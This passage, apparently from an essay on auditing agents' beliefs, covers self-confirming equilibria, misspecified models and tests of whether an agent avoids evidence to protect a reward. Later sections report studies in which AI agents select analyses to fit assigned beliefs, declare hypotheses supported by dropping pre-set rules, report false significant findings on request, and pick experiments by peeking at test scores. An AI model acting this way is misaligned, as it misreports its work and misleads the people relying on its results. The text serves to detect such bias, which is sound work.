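An agent may also never try an option because its prior predicts disaster. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can happen even to AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

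Leike and Hutter build what they call a dogmatic prior around any routine that a computer could follow. The prior puts most of its weight on a hypothesis in which the world behaves normally while the agent keeps to the routine, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. As long as the agent keeps to the routine, this hypothesis and the ordinary alternative make the same predictions, so no observation can shift the agent's credence between them, just as no number of dry trips can move the delivery robot from 0.4.

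Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent has a credence of about 0.99 in the disaster hypothesis, under which deviating from its routine earns 0. The agent then expects at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it keeps to the routine as long as the routine's expected reward is higher. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only observations that involve no loss of reward, and this agent expects to lose nearly all of its reward by deviating.

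*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and suggests adding exploration such as Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with a credence of 0.99 in disaster would act on the ordinary hypothesis about one time in a hundred, which is a good policy only if the disaster hypothesis is false.

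A logical error can also block a test. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. It can prove that taking the ten would yield nothing. The proof is valid because the agent takes the five, which makes "the agent takes the ten" false, and in logic a false statement implies anything. Since the agent never takes the ten, it never has an experience that contradicts the proof.

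Language models show a practical parallel. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) put descriptive labels on the options in a bandit task and found that informative labels made the models explore less. This improved performance when the labels matched the rewards and severely harmed it when they didn't.

Models also settle too early without such hints. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents could delegate work to either of two peers over 50 rounds, in each of 30 runs. They typically committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training on bandit tasks raised agents' scores but made them more likely to abandon exploration too soon. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports gains from running several attempts in parallel and from periodic summaries. Models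 in these tasks have no obvious reason to want a particular option to be the better one, so one-sided data from a language model is weak evidence of steering.

### A test of motive

Suppose the delivery robot has reached a credence of 0.85 and refuses another trip in the rain. It may be protecting its permission, which it would lose if it had an accident, or the trip may take time that it could spend on deliveries. To separate the two explanations, an assessor should hold the value of acting fixed, change only the reward for holding the belief, and see whether the robot chooses different evidence.

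In one condition, the operator gives the robot the permission reward of 1 only while its credence is at least 0.8. In the other, the operator gives the same reward whatever the robot believes. Both conditions use the same roads, accident losses, trip lengths and rule for when the robot may use the short cut. The assessor then finds out how much reward the robot would give up for one more rainy trip, assuming that the trip carries no loss and that no further tests follow.

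| What the robot cares about | Most it would pay if the reward depends on its credence | Most it would pay if the reward is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Accident costs only | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Accident costs and the permission reward | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| The permission reward only | −0.04 | 0 |

As calculated earlier, the trip is worth 0.11 for deciding whether to use the short cut. A robot that also wants the permission reward subtracts 0.04, because there is a 0.04 chance that an accident makes it lose a reward of 1. A robot that cares only about permission gains nothing from the trip, so it would need an extra reward of 0.04 to go.

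A robot with mixed motives would accept a trip that took no time in both conditions, so an assessor who offered only such trips would miss its interest in the belief. If the trip took time worth 0.2, all three robots would refuse in both conditions, and the assessor would learn nothing from the refusals. The assessor learns most when the robot is nearly indifferent between accepting and refusing. If the trip takes time worth 0.1, the robot with mixed motives accepts when its reward is guaranteed and refuses when the reward depends on its credence.

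If a robot is only under-exploring, its behavior should not change between the conditions. A robot that avoids rain because of one early accident, or because it started out expecting disaster, has the same reason to avoid it no matter how the operator pays for permission. Experimenters have varied the payoff of looking in studies of both people and AI models, as a later section describes.

The test can miss a motive in two ways. A trained system may keep following old habits after the rewards change, so it is safer to train two copies from the same starting point, one under each condition. The agent's stake in the belief may also be internal, so that changing the operator's rewards doesn't remove it. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes a proposed agent that tends to avoid gathering information when its value estimates are too optimistic, because the information might lower them. Such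 an agent would behave the same way in both conditions, even though it is protecting a belief.

### When the motive matters

Someone deciding only whether to trust the robot's present model can usually ignore its motive. If the robot has made only dry trips, its data contain nothing about the short cut in rain, whether it was avoiding bad news or saving time. The learner in the two-draw example is off by 0.25 on average whatever its reason for quitting. Trust should depend on which conditions the agent has tried, how often, and what made it stop. For this robot, the remedy is to collect data on the short cut in rain.

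The agent's motive starts to matter when it will collect that data itself. If the robot avoids rain to save time, the operator can reduce the time penalty for rainy trips or require ten of them, and the gap will close. If it avoids rain to keep its permission, it may make all ten trips in drizzle, which its log records as rain, so the operator would have to choose the days.

The distinction also matters when the agent knows something the assessor doesn't. Suppose the robot has felt its wheels slip on the short cut and then makes no more rainy trips. If it always avoids slow trips, the missing trips are little evidence about the road. But if it wants permission, they are like the silence of the loyal friend who promised to speak up only with good news, and the assessor should lower their own credence that the short cut is safe.

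Finally, the motive helps predict where the agent's other models will be weak. If a robot skips tests to save time, it will know least about whatever is slow to test. If it is steering its beliefs, the largest gaps will instead be in its knowledge of whatever could lose it a reward, and when the operator's approval depends on those same facts, the gaps will be where the operator relies on the model.

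## What predictive accuracy on the collected data can show

An assessor can avoid reasoning about motives by checking only whether the agent's model predicts well. There is a strong case for doing so. Anyone with the agent's log can compute a score from it, whereas the test of motive in the previous section required control over the robot's rewards. The same score also works for both a table of accident rates and a neural network that nobody can interpret.

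A good scoring rule also penalises wishful thinking. Under the logarithmic score, a model that gave probability p to what then happened receives a penalty of −ln(p), which is small when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. No model has a lower expected penalty than one that uses the true probabilities. If a flattering belief distorts a prediction, it therefore raises the agent's expected penalty whenever the log tests that prediction, whatever the agent's reason for holding the belief. However, the score cannot penalise distortions in predictions that the log never tests.

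### Models that agree on everything observed

Suppose an assessor compares two models, A and B, on a log of actions and results. The agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, is the same whichever model is true, so the chance of picking each action cancels out of the comparison. Only the results count:

likelihood ratio = product over all trips of P(result given action, A) / P(result given action, B)

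Two models are observationally equivalent under a policy if they assign the same probability to every result of every action the policy takes. Every factor in the product is then 1, so the ratio is also 1. No other score of predictive accuracy can distinguish the models either, because any such score depends only on the predictions and the results, which are the same for both models.

If the delivery robot drives the short cut only in dry weather, its data cannot distinguish "safe" from "unsafe". Both hypotheses give a dry trip a 0.99 probability of being clean and a 0.01 probability of ending in an accident, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at exactly 1 however many trips the robot makes. Their logarithmic scores are also equal, with a penalty of about 0.01 for each clean trip and 4.6 for each accident. A third hypothesis with the same dry-weather probabilities, but under which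 every rainy trip ends in an accident, would tie with them.

A robot with a credence of 0.9 that the short cut is safe and a robot with a credence of 0.1 both correctly expect accidents on 1% of dry trips, so they predict those trips equally well. Their accuracy is equal only under this policy. A single rainy trip would make it differ, but it takes several to settle whether the short cut is safe, as the next section shows.

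Good predictions can also reduce an agent's doubts about its model. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) describes an agent that worries the true model is missing from its set of candidate models and hedges against this. The worry weakens when a model explains past observations well. If the robot worked this way, a long run of dry trips could make it less cautious about its whole model, including the part about rain.

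### Beliefs that confirm themselves

An agent's beliefs determine its actions, and its actions determine which of its beliefs it tests. Economists call a stable state of this loop a self-confirming equilibrium if it meets two conditions. The agent's actions are the best ones given its belief, and the belief predicts correctly the results of those actions. Write q(y | a) for the true chance of result y after action a, and q_h(y | a) for the chance under hypothesis h. The second condition is then

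q_h(y | a) = q(y | a) for every result y, every action a that the agent takes, and every hypothesis h that it still believes possible

The condition places no restriction on actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose rain slows the robot down and the robot is sure that the short cut is safe. Driving only in dry weather is then its best choice, and its predictions about dry trips are correct. If the short cut is unsafe in rain, the robot's model is self-confirming but wrong about driving in rain, which the robot hasn't tried.

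Often no hypothesis the agent considers fits the data exactly. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, cover this case by requiring only that the agent believe the hypotheses that fit best. The fit depends on how often the agent takes each action, which we can write as a share s(a). A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a state in which the agent's actions are optimal given its belief, and every hypothesis it believes possible minimises

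misfit(h) = sum over a of s(a) × sum over y of q(y | a) × ln( q(y | a) / q_h(y | a) )

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount by which a hypothesis's logarithmic score exceeds that of the truth. It is zero only if the hypothesis is exactly right about that action. A self-confirming equilibrium is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which the misfit is zero.

Suppose the short cut is unsafe, with an accident rate of 20% in rain and 1% otherwise, but the robot's model has a single rate for all weather. The rate that minimises the misfit is the average over the trips the robot makes. If a tenth of them are in rain, the robot settles on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If half are in rain, it settles on 10.5%. Neither figure is the true rate in any weather, and the robot's choice of schedule determines which one it reaches.

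Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that even if the agent's actions never settle, its beliefs end up close to the hypotheses that best fit the data from its past mix of actions. An assessor who knows that mix can therefore work out which errors to expect.

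In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises students and then sees them perform again. The two performances are independent, so her comments have no effect. But she doesn't allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one. If she praises everyone above average and criticises everyone below it, her best-fitting belief is that criticism raises the next performance by about 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by the same amount.

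Her error shows up in her own data. When she praises a student who scored 2 standard deviations above average, she expects the student to score about 1.2 above next time, but such students average 0 above. An assessor would see this mismatch by grouping her predictions by first performance, and would see the single-rate robot's error by grouping its trips by weather. In a self-confirming equilibrium, no grouping of the data would reveal a mismatch.

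### Comparing a model with a rival

Most of this theory assumes that the agent never considers replacing its model. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, asks which wrong models last when the agent does consider alternatives. Each model in this framework is a finite set of hypotheses with a prior over them. The agent updates by Bayes' rule within its current model, takes the action that is best under it, and keeps track of how well a rival would have explained the same data. Its measure is the Bayes factor:

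Bayes factor = P(data given the rival) / P(data given the current model)

Each probability is an average over the model's hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The agent switches when the Bayes factor rises above a threshold α > 1 and switches back if it falls below 1/α. Statisticians often require a Bayes factor of 20 before calling evidence strong.

A full Bayesian would instead put a prior on the models themselves and average their predictions. Ba doubts that people can do this for every conceivable model, especially when the models rest on conflicting ideas, as the earth-centred and sun-centred accounts of the planets did.

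A model persists against a rival if the agent has a positive chance of eventually keeping it for good. Ba calls a model globally robust if it persists against every possible rival, including the truth. The central theorem is that a model is globally robust under some prior exactly when it has a stable self-confirming equilibrium. Stable here means that, from some prior, an agent that never considered a rival would have a positive chance of eventually taking only the equilibrium's actions.

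One half of the proof considers a model that keeps making wrong predictions about actions the agent keeps taking. Moving each prediction slightly towards the truth gives a rival model that fits better on average, so the evidence for the rival grows until it passes any threshold. A model without a suitable equilibrium is therefore replaced even when the rival is very similar. If the agent reaches such an equilibrium, its model predicts the data as well as the truth does, so the evidence for a rival cannot keep growing. For the robot that is sure the short cut is safe and drives only in dry weather, the Bayes factor in favour of the true model, in which the short cut is unsafe, stays at 1 and never reaches the threshold.

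### How entrenched the prior must be

The agent also has to survive the period before it reaches equilibrium, and this depends on its prior. Ba shows that, apart from some models in which an early result can trap the agent, a model is globally robust at a given prior exactly when it has a suitable equilibrium and

prior probability of the hypotheses that support such an equilibrium ≥ 1/α

The reason is easiest to see when the agent has only one action. Suppose the robot can make only dry trips, with a true accident rate of 1%, and its model gives a 4% prior to that rate and 96% to a rate of 5%. A rival model that puts all its prior on 1% will eventually assign the data 1/0.04 = 25 times as much probability, and a robot with a threshold of 20 will switch to it. If the robot's model gave the true rate a 10% prior instead, the factor could never exceed 10, and the robot would never switch.

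The prior that Ba calls "entrenched" in an early version of the paper can therefore be quite modest. An agent that switches models only at a factor of 20 needs to put just 5% prior probability on the right hypotheses, while one that switches at 1.25 needs 80%. Raising the threshold doesn't change which models can persist, but it lets them persist with less concentrated priors.

Correct models have to meet the same requirement, and some wrong ones meet it more easily. Ba describes a reader choosing among three news outlets in a world where half of all stories favour the left and half the right. The share of stories favouring the left is 60% at the left-wing outlet, 50% at the neutral one and 40% at the right-wing one. The reader wrongly assumes that the world must lean either left or right, and underestimates how slanted the partisan outlets are. A reader who believes the world leans left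 prefers the left-wing outlet, while one who believes it leans right prefers the right-wing outlet. Each sees the share of left-favouring stories they expected, 60% in the first case and 40% in the second.

The wrong model is globally robust at every prior because both of its hypotheses support an equilibrium. The correct model, which also allows a balanced world, is globally robust only if its prior on that world is at least 1/α. If the prior is lower, the reader can start with the correct model, switch to the wrong one and never return. Two such readers could hold opposite views of the world, each with a perfect predictive record.

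### Pessimistic investors and overconfident artists

An early version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), applies the theory to investing and finds that extreme pessimism about the stock market persists more easily than extreme optimism. Suppose shares return 5% a year on average and a savings account returns 1%. A pessimist who expects shares to lose 2% keeps their money in savings and earns 1%, as predicted. An optimist who expects shares to return 10% buys them and soon learns that they average 5%. The argument assumes that investors learn nothing about the market while they stay out of it, which is more realistic for private ventures than for listed shares, whose prices anyone can look up.

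A pessimistic belief is more likely to persist here because an agent that holds it avoids the action that would test it. In the robot's case, the optimist avoids the test, because a robot that believes the short cut is safe can still take it only on dry days. An assessor therefore can't use a belief's optimism or pessimism to tell whether it will be corrected.

In Ba's other example, an artist chooses an effort level of 0, 1 or 2. Effort a costs a × (a + 0.5), and average sales are (a + talent) × demand. The artist's true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. The artist is sure of their own talent, rightly or wrongly, and uses sales to work out demand.

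| Talent the artist believes in | Effort | Average sales | Demand the artist infers | Best effort for that demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (overconfident) | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 (overconfident) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The overconfident artist blames disappointing sales on weak demand and stops trying. Sales then exactly match the artist's belief in a talent of 2 and a demand of 1, so the artist never has reason to drop it, even though it costs them a fifth of their income (they earn 2 instead of 2.5). The underconfident artist alternates between efforts of 1 and 2, and no single level of demand explains both sets of sales. A rival model with the correct talent does explain both, so the artist eventually adopts it.

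In a more general version, Ba finds that any degree of overconfidence can survive comparison with nearby models, whereas underconfidence survives only within certain ranges. The result assumes that the return to effort increases with demand but does not increase with talent. Psychologists often explain overconfidence by the pleasure people get from thinking well of themselves. Ba's artist gets no such pleasure, so a flattering belief with a perfect predictive record is not by itself evidence of biased experimentation.

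### Too many rivals

Comparing a model with more rivals can lead an agent to abandon the true model, even though it might seem to make the test stricter. Ba (2025), in *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"*, proves this with an example that holds whenever the number of rivals exceeds α + 1.

An example with a threshold of 20 uses 22 rival models. An agent repeatedly uses one of two machines, each of which prints a number from 1 to 22 with equal chances. The agent incurs a loss whenever either machine prints a 1. The first machine is free, and the second charges a small fee. The agent starts with the true model, so it uses the free machine. Each rival model gives the correct probabilities for the second machine but assigns a probability close to 1 to a single number on the free machine, and that number is different for each rival.

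Suppose the first number is 7. The rival model that favors 7 gave it a probability of about 0.95, compared with 1/22 under the truth, so the Bayes factor is about 21 and the agent switches to that rival. Like all the rivals, it assigns a slightly too high probability to the free machine printing a 1, so the agent now pays the fee and uses the second machine. All the models make the same predictions about that machine, so the Bayes factors stop changing. The agent keeps a false model and pays an unnecessary fee forever, while predicting perfectly.

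Ba restores the original theorem, for agents free to start from a suitable prior, by requiring α to exceed the number of rival models. The argument uses Ville's inequality, by which the chance that any one rival's likelihood ever reaches α times the true model's is at most 1/α. With K rivals, the chance that at least one does so is at most K/α. An assessor who compares an agent's model with 100 alternatives and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true model should therefore require a factor of at least 2,000.

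Whether a model persists also depends on how the agent scores it. If the agent judges each model by its best-fitting hypothesis instead of its prior-weighted average, a larger model that contains the current one never fits worse. Under this scoring, no model is globally robust at any threshold when results vary continuously, as sales do. Even with a single rival and a prior-weighted score, no model is guaranteed to persist. For every model, Ba constructs a close neighbour that has a positive chance of permanently replacing it.

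### Data that the agent throws away

Observational equivalence can also arise after the agent observes the data, if it keeps only part of them. Ba describes work by Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein on agents that would notice implausible data but pay attention only to what is relevant to their decisions under their current model. Unlike the robot in dry weather, these agents cannot influence which data arrive, but they can still keep a wrong model because they ignore the observations that would count against it.

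The robot with a single accident rate could do the same. Its model treats the weather as irrelevant, so the robot has no reason to record it. Suppose the short cut is unsafe and rain falls at random on half of the robot's trips. The log then shows accidents on about 10.5% of trips, with no pattern, and the single-rate model fits it perfectly. Leaving out the weather removed the evidence against the model, but an assessor could recover that evidence by matching the trip dates to a weather archive.

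In other cases, an agent's choices end data collection early. Esponda and colleagues mention work by the economist Kevin He on people with the gambler's fallacy, who expect luck to reverse and learn from data that their own decisions have censored. For example, suppose a recruiter interviews a second candidate only after rejecting the first. Candidates average 50 points in both rounds, and those she rejects in the first round average 40. She expects the next candidate to make up half of any shortfall, so she predicts an average of 55 in the second round. When she sees an average of 50, she concludes that second-round candidates would average only 45 without this reversal.

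She never meets a second candidate after a strong first one, so she misses the cases in which the same fallacy would have raised her estimate. Her low opinion of the second round then leads her to accept weaker first candidates. If the first candidates she still rejects average 35, her estimate of the second round falls to 42.5. Throughout, her predictions for the interviews she holds are correct on average. An assessor could still find the error by checking whether second candidates do better when the first was worse.

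### Random exploration under a wrong model

An agent that uses Thompson sampling acts on hypotheses drawn at random from its credences, so it does some exploration without needing a separate rule for it. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study whether this exploration is enough when all of the agent's models are wrong. For two actions and two models that recommend different actions, they find three possible outcomes, depending on which model better fits the data from each action.

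If one model fits better whichever action the agent takes, the agent ends up believing it. The other two outcomes appear in Dai and colleagues' example of a firm choosing between a high and a low price. With made-up revenues:

| | Revenue at the high price | Revenue at the low price | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 6 | Low |
| Model A | 5 | 4 | High |
| Model B | 3 | 6 | Low |
| Model C | 8 | 6 | High |
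| Model D | 5 | 7 | Low |

A firm choosing between models A and B will settle on one of them, and which one depends on chance in the early sales. Each model correctly predicts sales at the price it recommends, so charging that price produces evidence for that model. As the firm grows surer of A, it draws B less and less often, and its exploration dies out. It can end up charging the high price and losing 1 in every period, even though its model predicts its sales perfectly.

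A firm choosing between C and D keeps changing its price, even though the market stays the same. When it accepts C, it charges the high price and earns revenue of 5, which supports D. When it accepts D, it charges the low price and earns 6, which supports C. This firm also loses revenue, but its log contains the failed predictions, so an assessor can see that something is wrong.

Dai and colleagues extend part of the analysis to larger sets of models and find that the conditions for all the models to remain in use become harder to meet as the set grows, so agents with many models should usually settle on one or a few. Random exploration therefore gives little assurance about a model the agent has already settled on.

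### What accuracy does detect

Accuracy reveals errors about conditions that the agent can't avoid. Suppose the robot sets out only in dry weather, but rain catches it on one trip in 20. If the short cut is unsafe, accidents happen on 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95% of trips. Over a thousand trips the robot would have about 20 accidents, while a model that treats the short cut as safe predicts 10. About 10 of those accidents would happen on the 50 rainy trips, where that model predicts at most one.

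The assessor needs a suitable score to see the difference between "safe" and "unsafe". If the assessor counts only how often each model's likelier result occurs, both models are right on about 98% of trips, because even a model that gives a 20% risk predicts a clean trip. The logarithmic score separates them, most clearly when the assessor reports it separately for each kind of weather. An average over all trips, which are mostly dry, would make the difference look small.

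The weather labels also have to be right. The robot that records drizzle as rain would show a 1% accident rate in "rain", just as its belief that the short cut is safe predicts. Breaking the results down by weather would then seem to confirm the belief for rain, where it is wrong.

Good predictions on dry trips are enough for an operator who will use the short cut only in dry weather. For any other use, the assessor should list the conditions in which the model will be used, check its accuracy in those the agent has encountered, and treat the rest as untested.

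Machine learning researchers usually insist on held-out data, which they use only to test a model, not to fit it. In cross-validation, they split the data into parts and use each part in turn as the test set. Both methods catch overfitting, which is mistaking chance patterns for real ones. If the robot's only three accidents happened on Tuesdays, a model that predicted accidents on Tuesdays would fit the log well but fail on held-out trips.

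Neither method separates "safe" from "unsafe" if the held-out trips come from the same dry-weather policy. Each held-out trip is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio on the test data is again exactly 1. Giving rare conditions extra weight doesn't help either if the agent has never tried them.

Splitting the data by condition can help if the log contains some rainy trips. The assessor fits the model to the dry trips alone and tests it on the rainy ones, which shows how well it carries over to weather it hasn't seen. If the log contains no rainy trips, the test data have to be collected under a different policy, for example by a second robot that drives the same short cut in all weathers. This comparison is less reliable the more the robots differ, since a robot with better tyres might have few accidents in rain on a road that is unsafe for the first robot.

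## Testing how the agent searched

A log of trips made only in dry weather fits a safe short cut and an unsafe one equally well, so an assessor needs evidence from outside the log to tell which it is. Making a few trips in the rain is often the simplest way to get it. The assessor can also compare the agent's conclusion with what other searchers found, or rerun the agent on altered results and see whether its choices change.

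### Sampling the untried conditions

Each rainy trip multiplies the odds between "safe" and "unsafe" by a likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to work out how many trips the assessor needs. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3.00 nats.

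A clean rainy trip has a probability of 0.99 if the short cut is safe and 0.80 if it is unsafe, so it adds ln(0.99/0.80) = 0.213 nats in favour of "safe". An accident has a probability of 0.01 or 0.20, so it adds ln(0.20/0.01) = 3.00 nats in favour of "unsafe". Weighting these by how often each result occurs gives the average evidence per trip for the true hypothesis:

If unsafe: 0.20 × 3.00 − 0.80 × 0.213 ≈ 0.43 nats

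If safe: 0.99 × 0.213 − 0.01 × 3.00 ≈ 0.18 nats

Both are Kullback-Leibler divergences, like the inner sum in the previous section's misfit formula, and both are zero for a dry trip. Dividing 3.00 by each figure gives about 7 trips if the short cut is unsafe and 17 if it is safe. If the assessor starts from the robot's prior of 0.4 instead of even odds, the results are about 6 and 19 trips.

By chance, the evidence can build up faster or slower than average. An accident on the first trip moves the odds from even to 20 to 1, but an unsafe short cut has a 21% chance of causing no accidents in seven trips. The assessor should therefore keep going until the odds reach 20 to 1 in either direction. By Ville's inequality, the chance of stopping at the wrong answer is then at most 5%. If the number of trips has to be fixed beforehand, the assessor could make 15 and pass the short cut only if none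 ends in an accident. This rule would pass an unsafe short cut 3.5% of the time and fail a safe one 14% of the time.

The trips can do damage, since seven rainy trips on an unsafe short cut cause 1.4 accidents on average. Sending the robot out empty reduces the damage. Sending it at half speed might too, but that would change the accident rates, so the results could no longer be used to answer the original question.

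An assessor also has to choose untried conditions in which the two hypotheses predict different accident rates. If both predict the same rate on Sundays, Sunday trips won't help to distinguish them, even if the robot has never driven on one. Picking days at random works, but slowly. With rain one day in four, the assessor would need about 28 trips if the short cut is unsafe and 66 if it is safe. The assessor shouldn't rely on the robot's own weather sensor, which reports drizzle as rain.

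### Comparing the result with other reasonable searches

Sometimes nobody can collect more data, for example when the evidence comes from surveys that ended years ago. A researcher still has to decide which outcome to study, whom to leave out, what to control for and which statistical model to fit. Statisticians call one complete set of these choices a specification. The studies below are about agents that choose among specifications for existing data. The robot's task is different, and I return to it after explaining the methods.

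*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether a belief would influence this choice. The researchers gave AI agents the same data and question, plus a short paragraph stating a belief, such as a view for or against immigration. They didn't tell the agents to look for a particular result. Each agent tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with access to its earlier results, and then picked one of the 100 to report. The experiment covered four questions, with 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs.

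One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Agents with an anti-immigration view tended to report that it does, and those with a pro-immigration view tended to report the opposite. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same surveys. A smaller gap remained even after the experimenters shuffled the immigration figures to break any real relationship.

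Reading the reports would not have exposed the problem. A different AI model reviewed all 160 reports for major methodological errors and passed 86% of them. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and 78% passed by majority vote. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so the 78% figure is rough.

Miao and colleagues logged every specification, so they could see where the bias entered. In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which specification to report. For example, two agents with opposing views saw essentially the same negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent accepted it, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between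 countries and planned a model that would remove them. Choosing the next test this way resembles biased experimentation. Choosing which result to report mainly misleads a reader who sees only that result and doesn't account for the other 99.

### The m-value

To judge a single reported result, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It is easiest to explain alongside the more familiar p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no real effect. The p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines a different analysis, drawn at random from those without major errors. If t is the reported result and T is the result of the random analysis, then

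m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

A small m-value means that few reasonable analyses give a result at least as extreme in that direction. The factor of 2 allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value using a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. An AI model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of one researcher with no stated belief. Many agents then analyse the data in these roles and log every specification. Reviewers remove specifications with major errors. The estimate is twice the share of the remaining results that are at least as extreme as the reported one.

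For the immigration question, this produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review, and cost about $100 in total. The middle 95% of their results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Of 897 results that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. If those results had been random draws from the agents' analyses, the figure would have been about 5%.

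The m-value depends on which analyses the agents try. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out that adding agents with more extreme views could make an extreme result look ordinary without changing the result or the data. An unusual result may also be correct if most of the other analyses share a weakness.

Agents seem to share habits. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. The agents disagreed for much the same reasons as human analysts, but they tried a narrower range of methods, and agents from different model families favored different measures. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement, but showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a great deal, mostly because the agents copied them. In trial runs where the agents weren't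 isolated, they found and copied one another's output. An assessor who uses agents for comparison should therefore keep them apart and include more than one model family.

Gao and Xiao suggest listing the possible choices instead of sampling them. One agent lists the choices, and a second rejects the invalid ones before any results are computed. A third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks its work. In ten published studies, the direction of the effect mostly held up across the valid combinations, but its statistical significance often didn't. The method costs tens of dollars per paper. It can still miss options if the first agent fails to list them.

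### Evidence that agents resist steering

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) also reports that agents with different personas reach different but defensible conclusions. But a stated belief had less effect in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, where Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies changed some of their methods, but not their average estimates.

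Alizadeh and colleagues then explicitly told the agents to select the results that best fitted this hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates still changed little, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. It did this mainly by leaving out the rule for what would count as support. The number of its conclusions that quoted a rule fixed in advance fell from ten under the neutral prompt to two under the new one. An m-value calculated from the estimates would not reflect this bias, which was in the verdicts.

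Codex hardly changed its verdicts, supporting the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 3. The share of its estimates that were significant and positive fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, while the share that were significant and negative stayed at about 24%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction didn't steer its choice of specifications. I doubt that, because positive effects count against the hypothesis here, and steering could also have reduced their number. With only 20 runs per condition, the change may also be due to chance.

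The effect of personas also seems to depend on the model. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao and colleagues had used, and got similar results. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none of the agents assigned opposing views reported a significant result that matched its view. The 72% figure therefore applies to particular models, not to AI agents in general. GPT-6-Luna still gave in to another kind of pressure. When the experimenters asked it for a compelling finding, it reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 simulated datasets that contained no effects.

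### Replaying the agent on altered data

An assessor can restart an AI agent from the same point, change the results it sees, and check whether its choices change with them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) did this with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine learning projects and write up the results. Both systems score their own experiments to decide which to pursue and report.

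Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A sound selection rule would pick the same candidate as before, because researchers are supposed to hold back the test data until they have chosen.

| System | Picks the best candidate, original scores | Picks it, test scores reversed | Picks the worst candidate, original scores | Picks it, test scores reversed |
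|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

"Best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation scores. Both systems evidently chose partly by test score, so their reported scores would tend to be too high. These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, but the same check works on any agent whose selection step the assessor can isolate.

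### The selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues use replay to correct a reported p-value. They simulated data from a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked four current agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% (GPT-6-Luna) of the time, compared with about 5% if the analysis had been fixed in advance. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on fresh data with no effects, the rate was between 4.1% and 5.9%, so the analyses were sound and the false findings came from how the agent chose among them.

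The selection multiplier, written λ, measures how strongly that choice depended on the result:

λ = P(agent picks this analysis, given a p-value at least as low as the reported one) / P(agent picks this analysis)

If the result played no part in the choice, λ is 1. If the agent picks the analysis twice as often when its p-value is that low, λ is 2. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by λ. With no real effect, a p-value of 0.01 or less turns up in 1% of all datasets, but in λ × 1% of the datasets for which the agent picks this analysis.

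The assessor estimates λ in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each well under the full size.
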